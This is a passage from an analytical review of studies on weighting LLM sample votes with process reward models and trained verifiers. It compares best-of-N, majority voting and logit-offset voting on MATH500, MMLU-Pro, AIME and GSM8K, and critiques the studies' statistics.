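Raw-score voting beat majority voting with all five PRMs, by 0.3 to 4.3 points, and the logit offset added another 0.2 to 3.2 points. Best-of-N did better than raw-score voting with the two PRMs that gave the highest accuracy, but 4.7 points worse with Qwen-PRM800K-7B. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported in 2023 that combining its PRM's scores with majority voting brought no noticeable improvement. That is plausible for a strong PRM, because best-of-N already does well with one.

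The majority-voting column contains an error or an unexplained change. Majority voting ignores the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row, but it is 2.1 points higher in the Skywork-PRM-1.5B row. The whole difference comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, whose majority accuracy is 5.2 points higher in that row than in the others. The samples or test questions for those two models must have differed in that row.

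Results within the Skywork row can still be compared fairly with each other, but not with those of other PRMs. On the three language models with matching baselines, Skywork's best-of-N lead over Qwen-PRM-7B shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.2.

The MATH questions also come from that dataset's training set, which some of the models may have seen. Majority voting with Mistral-7B got 51.3 percent of them right, but only 29.3 percent of MATH500, which consists of test questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only from 67.8 to 66.0 percent.

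MATH500 is therefore the safer benchmark, though it is much smaller. With 112 samples per question, the group tested its fitted weights on 300 questions:

| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Raw-score voting | Logit offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 48.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 59.1 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 49.4 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 50.1 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
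| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 54.2 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

Best-of-N now does worse than majority voting with three of the PRMs, up from one, and worse than raw-score voting with Skywork-PRM-1.5B. The larger number of samples may have hurt best-of-N, but the questions also changed, so these results can't separate the two effects.

The logit offset's average advantage over raw-score voting also falls, from 2.0 points on MATH to 0.8 on MATH500. On 300 questions, 0.8 points is between two and three questions.

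The same advantage looks much larger when measured in samples. According to the paper's results section, the logit offset surpassed the accuracy of raw-score voting with 37.1 percent of the computation on MATH (about 12 samples instead of 32) and 21.3 percent on MATH500 (about 24 instead of 112), averaged over all 35 pairs. Voting accuracy rises very slowly after the first few dozen samples, so matching even a small improvement can take many more samples. The paper estimates that after 127 questions, the savings offset the computation used to fit the weights, but this excludes the work of obtaining labelled questions.

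### Two models account for most of the gain

The results behind these averages differed widely between language models. With the four PRMs other than Qwen-PRM800K-7B, switching from raw scores to the logit offset raised accuracy on MATH by 3.5 to 6.1 points for the two DeepSeek models and changed it by −0.1 to 1.7 points for the other three. Best-of-N's lead over raw-score voting with Qwen-PRM-7B came entirely from the DeepSeek models.

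The DeepSeek models' accuracy in the PRM experiment is suspiciously low. A majority vote over 112 samples from DeepSeek-7B was right only 57.0 percent of the time. Kuang and colleagues cite the DeepSeek-R1 report for these models, so DeepSeek-7B is probably R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) reports 92 percent accuracy for that model on MATH500, with up to 32,768 tokens allowed per response.

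Perhaps many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, or the grading program failed to find the answer in them. Such responses could form a large group with low scores, and subtracting an offset would remove that group's lead in the weighted vote. The gain would be real, but discarding unfinished responses might achieve the same gain.

### How much better could the weights be?

Kuang and colleagues also used the correct answers to estimate the theoretical weight separately for each question. They rescaled the curves to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and compared each question's curve with the curve for the whole dataset. The mean squared difference was between 0.10 and 0.47, which corresponds to a typical gap of a third to two thirds of the full range. Some of this gap is noise, because each question's curve is estimated only from that question's samples.

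Voting with the per-question weights beat the logit offset by 2.5 to 4.1 points on MATH and by 4.4 to 7.0 points on MATH500. No practical method could achieve the full gain, because these weights are fitted using labels for the same samples whose votes are counted. If a question's only three correct samples score 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, the fitted curve will give high weight to scores near 0.42, even if the similarity of those scores is a coincidence.

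Part of the gap comes from not knowing how hard each question is. When the group gave its density method the true accuracy for each question instead of an estimate, the average result improved by 1.3 to 4.8 points, depending on the PRM.

A simulation supports the theory more directly. The group replaced the PRM scores with random numbers, drawn from one distribution for correct samples and another for incorrect ones, and used the same two distributions for every question. The density method reached 57.1 percent, compared with 55.8 for the logit offset and 54.9 for raw-score voting. It scored lower than the logit offset with real PRMs, whose score distributions vary between questions.

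Kuang and colleagues found positive fitted offsets, which they treat as proof that good votes need negative weights. They searched for the logit offset only between 0 and 1, so it could not have come out negative. Only the linear search, which ran from −1 to 1, could test the offset's sign, and it also found positive values. But a positive offset also weakens the advantage of larger groups, which can help even when no weight is negative.

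### Does the advantage carry over to other subjects?

On MMLU-Pro, Kuang and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a PRM named VersaPRM. They drew 16 samples per question in 11 subjects, fitted the weights on 50 questions per subject and tested them on about 100. Majority voting averaged 54.6 percent, best-of-N 57.0, raw-score voting 57.7 and the logit offset 58.8. The scores helped most in law, where raw-score voting reached 43.2 percent and majority voting 35.8.

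The logit offset averaged 58.2 percent when the group fitted it on one subject and tested it on the others, against 57.6 percent for raw-score voting. That gap is a little over half of the original advantage. The linear offset did worse than raw-score voting when fitted on four of the 11 subjects, although the paper describes its methods as consistently better in this test.

On MMLU-Pro, voting with per-question weights reached 75.9 percent, about 17 points above the logit offset. With only 16 samples per question, those weights probably reflect a good deal of coincidence in the labels.

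Another experiment used P(True), a model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, instead of PRM scores. On MATH500, raw-score voting and majority voting both reached 61.3 percent accuracy, while best-of-N reached 36.7 percent. The logit offset raised accuracy to 62.0 percent, a gain of about two questions.

### 280 comparisons without a clear winner

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested vote weights from models' own signals much more widely. It used eight configurations of Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two Qwen3 models each counted as two configurations because they ran both with and without a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Each configuration answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times.

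Six of the methods each weighted votes by one kind of signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response or the number of hedging words like "maybe". A seventh combined all six signals, with coefficients fitted on MATH-500. None of the weights came from a separately trained verifier like those in the PRM experiments. Testing the seven methods across eight configurations and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with majority voting.

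None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement from weighted voting after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighted and majority voting agreed in 98.5 percent of 65,576 decisions. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. If majority voting was right in the rest of those cases, the weights corrected about 569 decisions and made about 441 wrong, a net gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

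That is a very small gain, but the lack of significant results doesn't show that it is zero. The two rules differed on fewer than four decisions per comparison, on average. A two-sided sign test would need about 14 differences, all in favour of the weighted vote, to pass the strictest threshold for 280 tests. Most comparisons could not have reached significance even if every changed decision had been a correction. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative and relies more on the count of changed decisions.

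The agreement rate is also slightly inflated. One of the six signals measures agreement among the samples, and weighting an answer's votes by its popularity can't change the winner, so one seventh of the decisions had to match. Leaving them out lowers the agreement rate from 98.5 to 98.2 percent.

MATH-500 left little room for improvement. The four configurations with reasoning were right 95 to 96 percent of the time with a single sample and 96 to 97 percent with a majority vote over eight. The two Qwen3 models with reasoning got fewer than half of their samples right on only about 16 of the 500 problems. Even perfect weights could have changed the result on only a few problems, since some of those 16 may have had no correct sample.

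### When wrong answers coincide

The same study measured how often two wrong samples for a question give the same answer. The theoretical vote weight assumes that a model's mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options, which would make two wrong samples match one third of the time on a four-option question and one ninth of the time on a ten-option question.

| Benchmark | Even spread | Qwen3-8B without reasoning | Qwen3-8B with reasoning |
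|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 33% | 65% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 11% | 60% | 75% |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | Not defined | 38% | 51% |

Reasoning raised the figure on all five benchmarks for both Qwen3 models. Each comparison used the same model weights with and without reasoning, so differences in training can't explain the result. A more accurate model gets a harder mix of problems wrong, but that can't explain the result either. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two mistakes, the figure still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

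Voting is less useful on hard questions when samples make the same mistakes, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions that voting can get wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where majority voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors with or without reasoning.

A signal that is useful in one mode can mislead in the other. In the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens counted in the answer's favour when the model did not use reasoning, but against it when the model did. Althoubi suggests that the model has already committed to an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probability reflects that commitment rather than the chance that the answer is right.

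Calibration can also fail to carry over from one model family to another. When Althoubi fitted the combination on Gemma-3 and applied it to Olmo-3, the expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Ranking quality fell much less, from 0.870 to 0.837. A combination fitted on Qwen3, however, also had an error of 0.097 on Olmo-3.

### Trained verifiers with few samples

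Bondarenko and colleagues wanted a verifier small enough for a phone. They added a short question after each solution asking whether it was correct, and trained a single linear layer to turn the language model's internal state into a score between 0 and 1. The model has already processed the solution, so scoring adds little computation. They took the training data from the MATH training set.

They tested raw-score voting on MATH500 with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

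| Samples | Majority voting | Raw-score voting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 75.1% | 76.1% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 76.6% | 77.5% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 78.2% | 0.7 |

With two samples, the whole gain comes from breaking ties, and best-of-N would have done equally well. As samples are added, ties become rarer and the gain shrinks. Bondarenko and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, so their experiment doesn't show whether weighted voting beats it with four or more samples.

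The paper reports a 10 percent relative improvement with eight samples, from 71.0 percent for a single answer without random sampling to 78.2 percent. Majority voting accounts for 6.5 of those 7.2 percentage points.

In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Reinforcement learning already produces many solutions marked right or wrong. Their method, RL^V, uses these to teach the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the solution's vote weight.

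On the 2024 AIME, with a model that writes short solutions, raw-score voting consistently beat both majority voting and best-of-N with eight or more samples. For a model that reasons at length, the paper's main text reports the same trend, but an appendix contradicts it by reporting that best-of-N is the best strategy for a given amount of computation. The contest has only 30 questions, so chance could easily reverse a small difference.

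Without the extra training, the "Yes" probability was a much poorer guide to which solutions were correct. Best-of-N was much less accurate than both kinds of voting, which did about equally well. Sareen and colleagues also used the trained verifier on solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which solved only 34.1 percent of problems with one sample. The weighted vote was about five points more accurate than majority voting on these solutions. Weighting seems to help most when a weak solver is paired with a good verifier.

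Training one model to both solve problems and verify solutions can make it worse at solving. With one reinforcement learning method, giving verification more weight in training raised verification accuracy from about 50 to 80 percent but lowered problem-solving accuracy from about 54 to 35 percent. With another method, problem-solving stayed strong when verification had a moderate weight.

### What if most of the samples are wrong?

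The effect of weighting votes depends on whether the verifier can identify correct minority answers without overruling correct majorities. Korman (2026) measured both in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. The verifier is a model trained to write the reasoning that leads from a question to a given answer. It scores a solution by computing the probability of the solution's reasoning, given the question and the solution's own answer. It is also trained to assign higher probabilities to reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

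Korman drew 32 samples per question from the small model Qwen3-0.6B and kept only questions with both correct and incorrect samples. The test used GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target:

| Questions | Number | Best-of-N | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
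| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |

The Countdown result is impressive, but the task doesn't need a learned verifier because a simple program can check whether an expression reaches the target. Countdown answers are also whole arithmetic expressions, which contain more information about the reasoning than GSM8K's single-number answers.

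On GSM8K, best-of-N answered about 27 more questions correctly than majority voting where correct samples were in the minority, and about 23 fewer where they were in the majority. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 76.5 percent for best-of-N and 75.4 percent for majority voting. At these rates, best-of-N beats majority voting only if correct samples are in the minority on more than about 27 percent of the questions, and the actual share was 30 percent. A somewhat better solver could lower that share below 27 percent, and best-of-N with the same verifier would then do worse than majority voting.

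Using best-of-N for the first kind of question and majority voting for the second would have been right 81 percent of the time, but this requires knowing which kind each question is. A weighted vote is meant to get some of that benefit without this knowledge. Korman didn't test one. The verifier's scores would need to be transformed before they could be used as weights, because they are average log-probabilities and therefore negative.

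### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of verifier. On MATH500, majority voting over Qwen2.5-1.5B's samples was right 61.3 percent of the time. Weighting the same samples by raw PRM scores was right between 59.3 and 64.0 percent of the time, depending on the PRM. The weighting helped with three of the five PRMs tested and hurt with the other two.

A verifier's usefulness can also change with the task. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* had Falcon-40B-Instruct check its own reasoning steps for relevance, consistency and, in mathematics, correct arithmetic. The researchers combined these checks with the probability of the text to choose one of 40 solutions. On GSM8K, this gave 45.9 percent accuracy, against 40.5 percent when they used text probability alone. On coin-flip puzzles, adding the checks lowered accuracy from 72.8 to 64.0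 percent.

The number of samples matters because luck affects small votes more. Korman let each method stop sampling once it had enough evidence. With an average of about two samples on GSM8K, the verifier method scored 74.7 percent and majority voting 69.4 percent, a much wider gap than with all 32 samples. But weighting doesn't always help when there are few samples. Althoubi found almost no gain with eight.

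Room for improvement doesn't guarantee a gain from weighting either. When the Qwen3 models answered AIME problems without reasoning, weighting brought no significant gain, even though fewer than half of their samples were right on about 80 percent of the problems. The signals in that study were probably too weak or too similar across answers to the same question, whereas Sareen and colleagues had a trained verifier for their weak solver.

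Apart from Falcon-40B, every language model in these experiments has at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. With those systems, verifier weighting may have few votes to change on these benchmarks, as was already the case for the reasoning models on MATH-500. A useful test would need a large enough set of harder questions.

Many of these tests were also too small to reliably detect differences of a point or less. Suppose weighting corrects a wrong answer on 2 percent of questions and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 1 percent, raising accuracy by one point. Detecting that gain reliably takes roughly 2,300 questions, enough for about 70 results to change. MATH500 has 500 questions and one year of AIME has 30, so studies of the same rule could easily reach opposite conclusions by chance.
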